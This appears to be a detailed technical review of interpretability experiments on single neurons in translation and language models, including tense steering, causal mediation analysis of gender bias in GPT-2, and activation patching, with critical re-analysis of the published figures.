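In the published paper, μ₁ is the neuron's average activation for the original property, μ₂ is its average for the desired property, and the experimenter chooses β. Suppose a neuron averages 0.4 on words with a past-tense translation and −0.3 on words with a present-tense one, and the aim is to change past to present. Then μ₁ − μ₂ = 0.7. With β = −1, α is 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3, the present-tense average. With β = −2, α is 0.4 − 1.4 = −1.0, well below that average. A positive β moves the neuron away from the present-tense average, so β = 1 gives 1.1.

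As printed, the formula works only with a negative β. Bau and colleagues may have meant the labels the other way round, with μ₁ as the average for the target property. In that case, β = 0 gives the target's average and positive values overshoot it. The method is clamping under both readings, and both allow the same range of values for α, so the results don't depend on which is right.

### Tense changes more often than number or gender

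The main results come from an English–Spanish model. For tense, overwriting only the most predictive neuron worked best. Bau and colleagues reported what happened to each verb at the best value of α.

| English word | Past in the output | Present in the output | Both | Neither | Total | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past, to be made present | 85 | 820 | 9 | 311 | 1,225 | 67% |
| Present, to be made past | 1,586 | 256 | 30 | 1,363 | 3,235 | 49% |

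Only 7% of the past-tense words and 8% of the present-tense words kept their tense. The gap between the two success rates comes almost entirely from the "neither" column, which counts the English words that no longer corresponded to any tensed word (25% of the past-tense words and 42% of the present-tense words). Bau and colleagues counted these cases as partial successes because the original tense was gone. This is generous, because the column would include words the decoder dropped, nonsense words the tagger couldn't classify, and errors by the alignment program, which had learned from normal translations rather than damaged ones, as well as verbs that had become nouns or infinitives.

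Number and gender were harder to change. Overwriting the top five neurons gave the best success rates, 37% for number and 21% for gender. Overwriting more didn't help.

At the best setting for tense, BLEU fell by about 2 points, roughly the same drop as from zeroing the 50 least important neurons. This figure is hard to interpret because a perfect intervention would lower BLEU too. The reference translation has the verb in its original tense, and changing one verb in the middle of a sentence can break up to ten matches with the reference: one word, two pairs, three triples and four four-word sequences. The score also averages over a set of sentences, so a few badly damaged ones would barely change it.

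### "The interested parties" and other examples

Bau and colleagues printed several translations that they described as cherry-picked, so these examples show what a change looks like but not how often it works. The first uses the English phrase "The interested parties" and a neuron whose activation is negative on plural nouns and positive on singular ones. They overwrote the activation only at the word "parties".

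| Value of the neuron | Spanish output | Literal meaning | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | abiertas particulares | open particular | plural |
| −0.5 | Observaciones interesadas | interested observations | plural |
| −0.25, −0.125 or 0 | Las partes interesadas | the interested parties | plural |
| 0.125 | La parte interesada | the interested party | singular |
| 0.25 | Cuestion interesada | interested question | singular |
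| 0.5 or 1 | Gran útil | great useful | singular |

At 0.125, the noun, article and adjective all become singular, as desired, and agree with one another, even though the experimenters changed only one neuron at one source word. Bau and colleagues attribute the agreement to the decoder, which is itself a strong language model. Once it has written "La", a singular noun and adjective are by far the most likely continuation.

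However, the useful range is narrow. At 0.25 the noun already has the wrong meaning, and at 0.5 the phrase is nonsense. All these values lie within the LSTM's range of −1 to 1, so staying inside that range doesn't guarantee a sensible translation. This neuron's activation is presumably much closer to zero most of the time.

Setting a gender neuron to −0.25 or −0.5 changed the translation of the same phrase to *Los partidos interados*. The noun is now masculine, but *partidos* usually means political parties or sports matches, and *interados* is not a Spanish word. The method worked better on "Questions relating to information", whose translation normally begins with the feminine *Cuestiones relativas*. With the neuron at −1, the translation began with *Temas relativos*, which is masculine, grammatical and close in meaning.

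To test control of tense, they translated "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities" into all five languages and overwrote the tense neuron of each model. In French, *a appuyé* became *appuie*. In Russian, *podderzhal* became *podderzhivaet*. The decoder had to switch from a perfective verb to its imperfective partner because Russian perfectives have no present tense. The Arabic model also rephrased the object as "the efforts that the authorities invest". Chinese has no tense, but the model expressed part of the difference by adding *zhèngzài*, a marker for an action in progress, so the sentence now meant that the committee "is supporting" the efforts.

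The printed activation values do not match the order in which Bau and colleagues present the Spanish verb's transition, from *apoyó* (past) to *apoyaba* (imperfect) to *apoya* (present). The decoder wrote *apoyaba* with the neuron set to −3 and *apoya* with it set to 0. It wrote *apoyó* with the neuron unmodified, so at some value between −1 and 1. The imperfect therefore came from the lowest of the three values, not the middle one.

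### What the success rates leave out

A word counts as a success if it has the desired tense, number or gender, even if it is otherwise wrong. For example, *gran útil* would count as a singular translation of "parties" if the alignment program linked the two, and *partidos* would count as a masculine one. The success rates are therefore best taken as an upper limit on how often the method produces a usable translation.

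The results also lack a baseline, because the paper's text and tense table give no counts for unmodified translations. A translation model sometimes renders an English past tense as a present tense or a noun without any intervention, and the tagging and alignment programs make mistakes, so some of the 820 successes may already have been in the present tense. The text also doesn't report the effect of overwriting a different neuron in the same way.

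The tense counts give some evidence that the intervention controlled tense rather than merely destroying the information about it. If it had only destroyed that information, the decoder would have had to guess. Since 3,235 of the 4,460 words were in the present tense, about 73% of the guesses should be present and 27% past, so a guessing decoder would seem to do well at turning past into present. The Spanish example looks suspiciously like this, since setting the neuron to zero, which is simply ablation, was enough to produce the present. But in the opposite direction, 1,586 of the 1,842 present-tense words that came out with a single tense were past, or 86%, and guessing can't account for that. The 49% success rate for turning present into past is therefore better evidence of control than the higher 67% rate for turning past into present.

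The counts can't show whether this neuron is special, since other neurons might also shift the tense if they were set to values as extreme as some in the printed examples. Changing the tense required a value of −50 in the Chinese model, −20 in the French and +10 in the Arabic. Only the Russian value, −1, and the Spanish value, 0, are close to normal. With the averages in the worked example above, −50 would require a β of −72. The decoder also computes its attention weights from the hidden states, so a value of that size may change which source words it draws on as well as what it gets from them.

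The paper describes one set of sentences for choosing the neurons and mentions no separate set for the final count. Using the same sentences for both would tend to inflate the success rates. The effect is probably small for tense, because the experimenters chose only one neuron and one value, based on more than a thousand verbs in each direction.

### Are number and gender more distributed than tense?

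Bau and colleagues conjectured that number and gender are distributed over many neurons, and that this makes them harder to control. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2019) ranked neurons by the weights of classifiers trained on them and found that open classes of words, such as nouns and names, are much more distributed over the network than closed ones. This is consistent with the conjecture, since number and gender are properties of nouns, but a model could spread "is a noun" over a hundred neurons and still keep "is plural" in one.

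In the English–Spanish model whose neurons Bau and colleagues catalogued, the plural neuron identifies plural nouns with an F1 of 0.85, while the best tense neuron reaches only 0.59. The two tasks differ, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but by this measure number is less distributed than tense. The low success rate for number may show that the decoder also relies on other neurons, or on other words that mark a plural, such as "these" and "are", which the experimenters left alone.

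Overwriting more than five neurons brought no improvement, which also counts against the conjecture, because it should have helped if many neurons each carried a share of the information. The conjecture could still be true, since ranking neurons one at a time is a poor way to assemble a group. The five best predictors may all carry the same information, and the decoder may use none of them.

I think the 21% success rate for gender has more to do with Spanish than with the network. The decoder can swap a verb's present form for its past form, but a Spanish noun for a thing usually has one fixed gender. *Cuestión* is always feminine, so the decoder can make the translation masculine only by finding a masculine noun with a similar meaning, such as *tema*, and often none exists. UN documents are mostly about measures, questions and resolutions, so the success rate could be low even if a single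 neuron held all the information about gender. Restricting the test to nouns that have both forms, such as *director* and *directora*, would separate the two explanations. Those are also the nouns that matter for gender bias.

A later experiment suggests that some properties are harder to control even when the method isn't limited to a few neurons. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) changed English tense and aspect (the difference between "drives", "is driving" and "has driven") in two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They did this by adding a direction to the hidden state. A direction can involve every neuron in the layer, so the property doesn't have to be concentrated in a few of them. Although probes identified both properties almost perfectly, with F1 scores of 1.0 for tense and 0.98 for aspect, aspect was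 much harder to control. When the models wrote a sentence of their own, the method produced the desired tense without degenerate text in 94% and 96% of cases, but the desired aspect in only 66% and 51%.

In the same experiment, when Klerings and colleagues asked the models to repeat a given sentence, or to convert it to another tense or aspect, the best success rate for tense dropped to 73%, closer to the 67% for translation. Translation is similar in that the source sentence already specifies a tense, which the intervention has to override.

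### Control in later translation models

Bau and colleagues left transformers for future work, and no one appears to have published a repeat of their single-neuron protocol in a transformer built for translation. In *Analysis of Neurons in a Transformer Neural Machine Translation Model*, Ruiz Wilson (2024) found neurons associated with particular output languages in the last MLP of a multilingual translation transformer, but did so by analysing weights and activations rather than by repeating that protocol.

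The closest successor uses general language models that translate when prompted. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, changed tense, number and gender in translations between English, French, German and Turkish. (They left out gender for Turkish, which doesn't have it.) They deliberately avoided single neurons, on the grounds that changing one often affects unrelated concepts too. They used a sparse autoencoder instead, a second network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

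hidden state = constant + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + error

Each v is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature at the current token. Most f values are zero. The experimenters clamped one feature to a value c and left the rest of the sum unchanged. This moves the hidden state by (c − f) × v, which changes many neurons in fixed proportions. Otherwise the method is much like the one from 2018, since both hold one number for each concept at a chosen value while the model translates.

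In other respects the experiment improves on the earlier one. Bau and colleagues had to find a separate tense neuron for each model, whereas Brinkmann and colleagues chose features that a single model already used for several languages, so the same feature could change the tense of a French or a German translation. They generated every translation with and without the intervention and counted a success only if a probe assigned different labels to the two, which gives each sentence the baseline that the earlier experiment lacked. They also checked the probes for the other concepts and found that changing one concept rarely affected another. The evaluation was small, with 64 constructed examples per setting.

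Changing a single feature was often enough to change the translation, but for some concepts it often failed. Several earlier difficulties also recurred. The experimenters had to adjust the clamped value for each concept and language, usually setting it beyond the range the feature reached on ordinary text. Extreme values often produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. Brinkmann and colleagues also noticed, but did not systematically measure, that some features strongly affected a probe without comparably affecting the model's output.

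## 2020: gender bias in GPT-2 traced through neurons by causal mediation analysis

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) aimed to measure how much of the gender bias in GPT-2, a family of transformer language models that OpenAI had released in 2019, passes through each neuron, rather than change what the model writes. They replaced each neuron's value with a counterfactual one, which they got by running the model on a second sentence that differed in one word. Bau and colleagues had chosen the values themselves when they overwrote neurons in translation models, and some of those values lay far outside anything the network produces. *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, a shorter version of the 2020 paper, was presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS the same year.

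### A drug, a headache and an aspirin

Causal mediation analysis separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. In a medical example that the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave in 2001, a drug causes headaches, so patients who take it also take aspirin, which itself affects the disease that the drug is meant to treat. A trial that compares patients with and without the drug measures the total effect, which combines the drug's own effect with the aspirin's. The aspirin is a mediator, because part of the drug's total effect passes through it.

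We can separate the two routes by comparing two hypothetical cases with no treatment. The natural direct effect is how much patients' outcomes would change if they took the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. The natural indirect effect is how much their outcomes would change if they didn't take the drug but took as much aspirin as it would have led them to take.

Medical researchers can't observe either case in a patient, so they have to estimate these effects using assumptions. A language model can process the same sentence repeatedly with its neurons set to any values, so Vig and colleagues could compute both effects directly. In their analysis, an edit to the text corresponds to the drug and a neuron corresponds to the aspirin.

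The outcome is a measure of bias. After "The nurse said that", a model might continue with "she", which fits the stereotype, or "he", which goes against it. The measure is the ratio

y = probability of the anti-stereotypical word / probability of the stereotypical word

A value below 1 means that the model leans towards the stereotype. GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y was 3.1/22.4, or about 0.14. When the experimenters changed "nurse" to "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, and y rose to about 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. (The unrounded ratios would give 93.8.)

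For the other two effects, let y(nurse, man) be the ratio when the model reads "The nurse said that" while one neuron holds the value it would have had for "man". Then

total effect = y(man, man) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

natural direct effect = y(man, nurse) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

natural indirect effect = y(nurse, man) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

Vig and colleagues average each of these over all their sentences. The table applies the formulas to the nurse example. The numbers in its last two rows are invented. They assume a neuron that multiplies the ratio by 1.07 in either sentence when it changes from its "nurse" value to its "man" value.

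| Quantity | Word in the text | Neuron's value taken from | Ratio of "he" to "she" | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | nurse | nurse | 0.14 | none |
| Total effect | man | man | 13.1 | 92.6 |
| Natural direct effect | man | nurse | 12.24 | 86.4 |
| Natural indirect effect | nurse | man | 0.15 | 0.07 |

In a linear model, the direct and indirect effects would add up to the total effect. Here their sum is about 6 less than the total, because the neuron changes the ratio by 7% in both sentences, and 7% is a much larger absolute change when the ratio is already 13.1.

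### Replacing one neuron at the word "nurse"

A neuron in this study is one coordinate of the vector that represents a word at a given layer. The word embedding, the vector with which the model starts for each word, counts as layer 0. To measure the indirect effect of one neuron, the experimenters do the following:

1. They run the model on "The man said that" and record the neuron's activation at "man".
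2. They run it on "The nurse said that" and overwrite the same neuron at "nurse" with the recorded value. The later layers then compute their results from the altered vector.
3. They read off the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word, divide the new ratio by the old one, and subtract 1.

They repeat this for every neuron and every sentence. Seventeen templates, such as "The … said that" and "The … cried because", combined with 169 professions give 2,873 sentences. For stereotypically male professions, such as doctor, they replace the profession with "woman" and use the ratio of "she" to "he". Each profession is a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary, so it occupies the same position in the sentence as its replacement.

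Vig and colleagues tested the four published sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to about 1.6 billion parameters, and a distilled version with 82 million. As a control, they also measured a GPT-2 small with random weights. Its average total effect was 0.12, compared with 112.3 for the trained model, so nearly all of the effect comes from training. The logarithm of the total effect correlated moderately (0.35 to 0.45) with people's ratings of how gendered each profession is.

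The total effect isn't a pure measure of stereotyping, because it also reflects whether the model has learned which pronoun goes with "man". A model that gave "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse" but had a ratio of 13.1 after "man" would still have a total effect of 12.1.

The effects vary widely between professions. For GPT-2 small, the paper gives an average of 129.4 for stereotypically female professions and 15.2 for stereotypically male ones, and suggests that society views women's professions more narrowly. But the two labels seem to be swapped, because the overall average of 112.3 is close to the figure given for female professions, while the paper lists 130 male professions and only 29 female ones.

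### How few neurons is 4%?

Vig and colleagues ranked the neurons in GPT-2 small by their individual indirect effects, then replaced increasingly large sets of them together, starting with the highest-ranked. Replacing about 4% of the neurons had the same average effect as replacing all of them. Of that 4%, 57% were in layers 0 and 1. Most of the remaining neurons added little, and many reduced the effect. Vig and colleagues concluded that gender bias is sparse, meaning that a small part of the network produces most of it.

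GPT-2 small has 768 neurons in each of its 13 layers, counting the embedding, for a total of 9,984. Four per cent is therefore about 400 neurons, far more than the single unit with which Radford and colleagues classified reviews. The individual effects sum to 4.0, so a neuron raises the ratio by only 0.04% on average.

The concentration in layer 0 is also less informative than it looks, because replacing a few hundred neurons in the first two layers comes close to replacing the word. The model receives a word only through its embedding. If an experimenter replaces all 768 embedding neurons of "nurse" with those of "man", the model computes exactly what it would have computed for "The man said that", whatever its weights. These 768 neurons, 7.7% of the total, are therefore certain to reproduce the whole effect. Vig and colleagues discovered that about half as many are enough if the experimenter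 picks the strongest ones, and that some of these are in later layers.

The early layers did not dominate in another experiment, in which Vig and colleagues replaced the professions with "person" and measured the probability of "they". Of the 100 neurons with the largest effects in GPT-2 small, only about 30 were in the embedding and first layer, and the rest were spread over most of the other layers. Vig and colleagues took this as evidence that the embeddings contain little gender-neutral information. The comparison is imperfect because "they" after "The accountant said that" can also refer to another group of people, and the model's probabilities do not distinguish the two meanings. But the method doesn't force the top neurons into the first two layers, so the pattern for "he" and "she" reflects something the model learned.

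The selected 4% of neurons match the full effect on average, but the same 400 neurons may not reproduce it for every profession. Vig and colleagues don't describe checking the selection on a separate set of professions. The other 96% may also contain information about gender. Some neurons push the ratio up and others push it down, so a selection of the strongest upward ones can reach the full effect while leaving much of the relevant information untouched.

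### Do the neurons work together?

Replacing all the neurons together has, by definition, the same effect as changing the word, which is 112.3 in GPT-2 small. The effects of replacing each neuron alone sum to only 4.0. In GPT-2 xl, the largest model, the two figures are 225.2 and 2.9. Vig and colleagues inferred that neurons amplify one another's effects.

The inference depends on the scale. On a ratio scale, neurons that act independently multiply the ratio instead of adding to it. If ten neurons each raise the ratio 1.6-fold, whatever the others do, each has an effect of 0.6, and their effects sum to 6. Together they raise the ratio 1.6¹⁰-fold, or about 110-fold, which is an effect of about 109. The combined effect is far larger than the sum even though the neurons do not cooperate.

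If independent effects sum to S, their joint effect under multiplication is at most e^S − 1, and it approaches that limit when the sum consists of many tiny effects. The last column of the table gives this limit for each model, to show how much of the reported gap multiplication could explain.

| Model | Sum of single-neuron effects | All neurons replaced together | Limit for independent neurons |
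|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 distil | 6.8 | 130.9 | 897 |
| GPT-2 small | 4.0 | 112.3 | 54 |
| GPT-2 medium | 3.5 | 116.0 | 32 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.1 | 96.9 | 7 |
| GPT-2 xl | 2.9 | 225.2 | 17 |

Multiplication is more than enough to account for the joint effect in the distilled model. It could account for about half of the effect in GPT-2 small and less than a tenth in the two largest models, so real synergy seems possible in the larger models.

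However, the limit holds for a single sentence, while the reported figures are averages over thousands. If the single-neuron effects sum to 2 for one sentence and 6 for another, the average sum is 4, as in GPT-2 small, but the limits are about 6 and 402, which average 204. Since the effects vary so much between professions, independent neurons could produce averages well above the last column.

A second complication, which works in the other direction, is that the reported sum probably counts some of the same influence more than once. It includes neurons from both the embedding and later layers, but replacing the embedding alone produces the whole effect, and the later neurons partly pass on what the embedding supplied. Counting only the embedding's neurons would lower the limit for independent neurons and leave more of the effect for synergy to explain. The published averages don't show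 which complication matters more.

In an appendix, Vig and colleagues repeat several of the analyses with other measures of bias. One is the difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she" after rescaling them to sum to 1. They report that the results are robust, with somewhat less sparsity in absolute terms. But the appendix doesn't compare the sum of the individual neuron effects with their joint effect under these measures, so it doesn't show whether the synergy also occurs with them.

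The gap between the joint effect and the sum of the individual effects might largely disappear on some scales. In the example of ten independent neurons with a starting ratio of 0.14, each neuron alone raises the rescaled probability of "he" by 0.06, for a sum of 0.60, and all ten together raise it by 0.82. On this scale the joint effect is 1.4 times the sum instead of 18 times. If the model starts with "he" and "she" equally likely, the same neurons have a joint effect of 0.49 and a sum of 1.15, and would seem to weaken each other's effects. The natural test would be to measure the change in the logarithm of the ratio for each sentence. Independent multiplications add up on that scale, so any remaining difference would be an interaction.

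Neurons do interact. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) intervened on language models and found substantial nonlinear effects that varied between neurons. They also developed a method for choosing neurons that accounts for interactions across layers. How much interaction there was in the 2020 data is still unknown, because the choice of scale hides it.

Attention heads seemed to give the opposite result. Vig and colleagues tested them with longer sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", compared the probabilities of "was caring" and "was screaming", and changed "she" to "he". Instead of a neuron's activation, they replaced a head's attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each earlier word. Replacing ten of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small matched the effect of replacing them all, and the first six were in layers 4 and 5 rather than at the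 bottom of the network. The sum of the individual effects was within about 11% of the joint effect, so Vig and colleagues concluded that heads work mostly independently. But the total effect in this test was only 0.25, and small effects give nearly the same total whether they add or multiply. Ten independent effects of 0.02, for example, give 0.20 if they add and 0.22 if they multiply. The contrast between synergistic neurons and independent heads may therefore come largely from the size of the effects in the two tests.

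### Other models and the limits of the test

Vig and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on five other kinds of transformer. Transformer-XL and XLNet generate text as GPT-2 does, while BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa fill in missing words. The results for attention heads in Transformer-XL and XLNet resembled those for GPT-2, which is the main support for the paper's claim to have found general patterns.

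The neuron results agreed less well across models. In GPT-2, the effects were strongest in the embedding and first layer and then dropped sharply. None of the other models had quite this pattern. In most of them the effects declined gradually, and in Transformer-XL they rose over the first third of the layers. Vig and colleagues said they had no compelling theory for the differences. Total effects on the list of professions also varied widely, from 0.7 for base XLNet to 36.2 for Transformer-XL, while every trained GPT-2 model was near or above 100. The paper reports that larger versions of a model generally have larger total effects, but on the professions BERT and RoBERTa showed the reverse. The total effect was 3.7 for base BERT and 1.8 for large BERT.

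The sentences were very simple. On NeurIPS's page of referee reports, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020), one referee objected that only the noun changes, although verbs such as "cried" and "drove" can have gender associations too. The same referee doubted that gender bias would still be concentrated in a few components in sentences with more complex structure. Another pointed out that testing interactions between individual neurons would take far too much computation. The 9,984 neurons form nearly 50 million pairs, and each pair would need its own run on every sentence.

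The study also did not demonstrate control over generated text. Vig and colleagues measured the probability of the next word but did not let the model continue and count how the text changed. They mentioned fairer generated text as a future application, and later groups tried to reduce bias by altering neurons. The 2020 procedure would need some adaptation for this, because it requires a second sentence that differs in the right word. If the experimenter has that sentence, changing the word in the prompt is simpler than replacing 400 neurons.

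Causal mediation analysis improves on the measurements in the translation experiments in three ways. Every sentence has its own unmodified baseline. Each replacement value occurs naturally, though a vector that combines values from "nurse" and "man" may not. The outcome is a probability, so the experimenters do not need tagging and alignment programs to decide whether a change succeeded.

### From mediation to activation patching

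The method spread well beyond gender bias. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of causal work on neural networks, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) trace the first hints of the current wave to work from 2017–2018 that manipulated neurons directly. Bau and colleagues then applied this idea to translation. The survey's authors credit Vig and colleagues with making the field widely popular. They define an indirect effect more loosely than Pearl does, as any difference in output between a normal run and a run in which the experimenter sets a component to some other value, such as its value on another input, an average or zero. By this definition, ablation also measures an indirect effect.

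In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021), Finlayson, Mueller and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, studied how models make a verb agree with its subject. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced causal tracing, a method for finding where a model recalls a fact. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes the method's three runs. In the first, the model reads a prompt and the experimenter records the probability of the correct answer. In the second, the experimenter adds random noise to the subject of the sentence, which lowers that probability. In the third, the experimenter repeats the noisy run but restores the original activations of one layer at one word. If the correct answer becomes likely again, those activations carried information needed to produce it.

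*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) calls this essentially causal mediation analysis. Causal tracing differs from the gender study mainly in using noise instead of a changed word and in restoring a whole vector instead of single neurons. The method pointed to MLPs in the early and middle layers, at the last word of the subject. Unlike Vig and colleagues, the researchers then tested their finding by editing the model's weights at various layers and words. The edits worked best at the last word of the subject in the middle layers.

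The more general name for this technique is now activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, treat causal tracing and causal mediation analysis as other names for it. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such techniques for people outside the field, gives an example in which a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". As in the nurse experiment, the experimenter copies an activation from the first run into the second and checks whether the answer shifts towards "Paris".

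*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that this technique could lead to different conclusions about the same model, depending on how researchers corrupt the input and measure the output. The results also depend on the direction of copying. An experimenter can insert the "man" value into the "nurse" sentence, as Vig and colleagues did, or the "nurse" value into the "man" sentence. The invented neuron in the table above has an effect of 0.07 in the first case. In the second, it lowers the ratio from 13.1 to 12.24, an effect of about 6.1 relative to the baseline of 0.14.

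Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the difference between the two directions is an interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it:

interaction = y(man, man) − y(nurse, man) − y(man, nurse) + y(nurse, nurse)

For the invented neuron this is 13.1 − 0.15 − 12.24 + 0.14, or 0.85, which becomes about 6 after division by the baseline ratio. Its direct and indirect effects fell short of the total by the same amount. The terminology can mislead, because Vaidvanathan and colleagues use "natural indirect effect" for the second direction of copying and call the quantity that Vig and colleagues measured the "pure" indirect effect.

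The interaction is zero if the output responds linearly to the change, and it tends to be small if the two inputs are very similar. Vig and colleagues had found that the two directions nearly agreed for attention heads, and they used this to explain why direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total. Vaidvanathan and colleagues think the directions agreed because the two prompts differed only in "she" and "he". In their own tests, the rankings of heads in the two directions had a correlation of 0.603 on the gender-bias task, 0.996 on subject–verb agreement, and 0.15 on a task in which GPT-2 medium has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. So even on the gender task, which heads count as most important depends partly on the direction of copying. Vaidvanathan and colleagues did not test individual neurons.

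They looked most closely at GPT-2 small on the task with two names, where earlier researchers had already worked out what many of the heads do. One head ranked first of 144 in one direction and twelfth in the other. Disabling the 26 heads known to perform the task reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured as the difference between the two names' scores, by 4.75. Disabling all 144 reduced it by only 3.68, because the other heads, which normally help, shift the scores towards the wrong name once the 26 are disabled. Many neurons in the gender study also reduced the effect when added to the set.

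One of the NeurIPS referees raised a different worry, that mediation analysis assumes there are no hidden common causes and that connections which bypass a neuron might violate this assumption. This is mostly not a problem for measuring the effect, because the experimenter sets the neuron directly and can inspect every other part of the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that a component's indirect effect has a single correct value, since the model and the intervention are both fully specified, but that a large effect does not show that the mechanism is located in that component, because different sets of components may each be enough to produce the behaviour. In GPT-2 small, for example, the full embedding of the profession reproduces the whole effect, and so does a selection of 400 neurons from many layers.

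Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) adds that the field's results are usually single estimates from a limited set of prompts and can change considerably with the sample. The figures of 4% and 57% are also single estimates, based on 17 short templates, and Vig and colleagues gave no margin of error for either.

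## 2018–2022: neurons that encode a property and neurons the model uses

Bau and colleagues chose neurons to overwrite by how well each one predicted the tense, number or gender of a translated word. Vig and colleagues ranked neurons by how much replacing each one's activation changed the odds of "he" and "she". Between 2018 and 2022, several groups compared these two approaches and found that they often pick out different neurons.

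One neuron can predict a property better than another but affect the output less when changed. In an invented example, neuron A averages 0 on singular nouns and 1 on plural ones, with a standard deviation of 2 within each group. Neuron B averages 0 and 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the activations are normally distributed and both kinds of noun are equally common, the best threshold on A classifies 60% of nouns correctly and the best threshold on B classifies 98%, so a ranking by prediction puts B far ahead. But if the later layers give both neurons the same weight, moving A from its singular average to its plural average changes the output five times as much as doing the same to B. This happens because prediction depends on the gap between the averages relative to the spread, while the effect of an intervention depends on the size of the change and how strongly the rest of the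 network responds to it.

### Selective units in image classifiers

Some of the first systematic evidence came from networks that classify images. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units that respond to a single class matter more to a network than units with no obvious preference. For each unit they computed

class selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

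Here μ₁ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ₂ is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8.

They then zeroed the units one at a time and measured how much worse the network performed on test images. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the drop in performance was only 0.095. In an eleven-layer network for small photographs it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less harm. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and Barrett summarised the work for general readers in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (2018). They listed sentiment neurons among the easily interpretable units that researchers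 had concentrated on, and concluded that such units were no more important than those that were hard to interpret.

Overall performance is a poor test for a unit that matters to only one class, so this is weaker evidence against the search for tense or gender neurons than it seems. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that recognises 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point loss on one class in 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

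Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity poorly predicts how much removing it affects overall accuracy, but found that it does predict the largest loss in accuracy for any one class. By the same reasoning, removing a neuron that a language model uses only for the past tense might barely change its average performance.

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that studies of selectivity could have had conflicting results because they relied on ablating single units, which can mislead when units are redundant. Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to develop selective units. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by penalising selectivity during training. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), their networks did not need selective units and in some cases worked better without them. That result is about how a network might have developed,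 and doesn't identify which units control an existing one. Morcos and colleagues also cautioned that their findings might not extend to other features, because they had measured selectivity for classes.

### Two units that carry number across a sentence

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) used ablation to study subject-verb agreement. In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb has to agree with "boy", not with the nearer noun "cars". They counted the model as correct if it gave "greets" a higher probability than "greet", so guessing would score 50%. The model was an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia. They generated 600 sentences for each combination of sentence structure and grammatical number, then zeroed each of the 1,300 units in turn.

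In the second layer, zeroing unit 776 substantially reduced accuracy only when the subject was plural, and zeroing unit 988 did so only when the subject was singular. In the table, a dash means a reduction of less than 10%.

| Example sentence | Intact model | Unit 776 zeroed | Unit 988 zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100% | – | – |
| The boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7% | – | 82% |
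| The boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3% | 79.2% | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| The boys near Pat greet | 68.9% | 39.9% | – |

No other unit, when zeroed, consistently lowered accuracy to around chance on the hard sentences, where a noun or name of the other number stands between subject and verb. The sentiment and translation experiments lacked this comparison with every other unit. The choice of sentences also mattered. On a standard test set of sentences from real text, zeroing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but zeroing unit 988, the singular unit, had little effect, so testing on that set alone would have missed it.

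Both number units keep their forget gate (f in the LSTM equations) close to 1 and their input gate (i) low between the subject and the verb, so their memory holds the subject's number while the model reads other nouns. Lakretz and colleagues traced this behaviour partly to unit 1150, whose memory value is positive from the subject to the verb and drops sharply afterwards. Unit 1150 has exceptionally large positive weights to both number units' forget gates and exceptionally large negative weights to their input gates. While active, it therefore pushes the forget gates up and the input gates down, which helps both units preserve the stored number and limits new input.

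They found unit 1150 by training a regression to predict how deeply each word is nested in the sentence's grammatical structure, in which this unit had one of the largest weights. Ablating all the units with unusually large weights together lowered accuracy on most kinds of sentence with an intervening noun more than ablating random groups of the same size did. The paper gives no accuracy for ablating unit 1150 alone, so the evidence that the model uses it is less direct than for the two number units.

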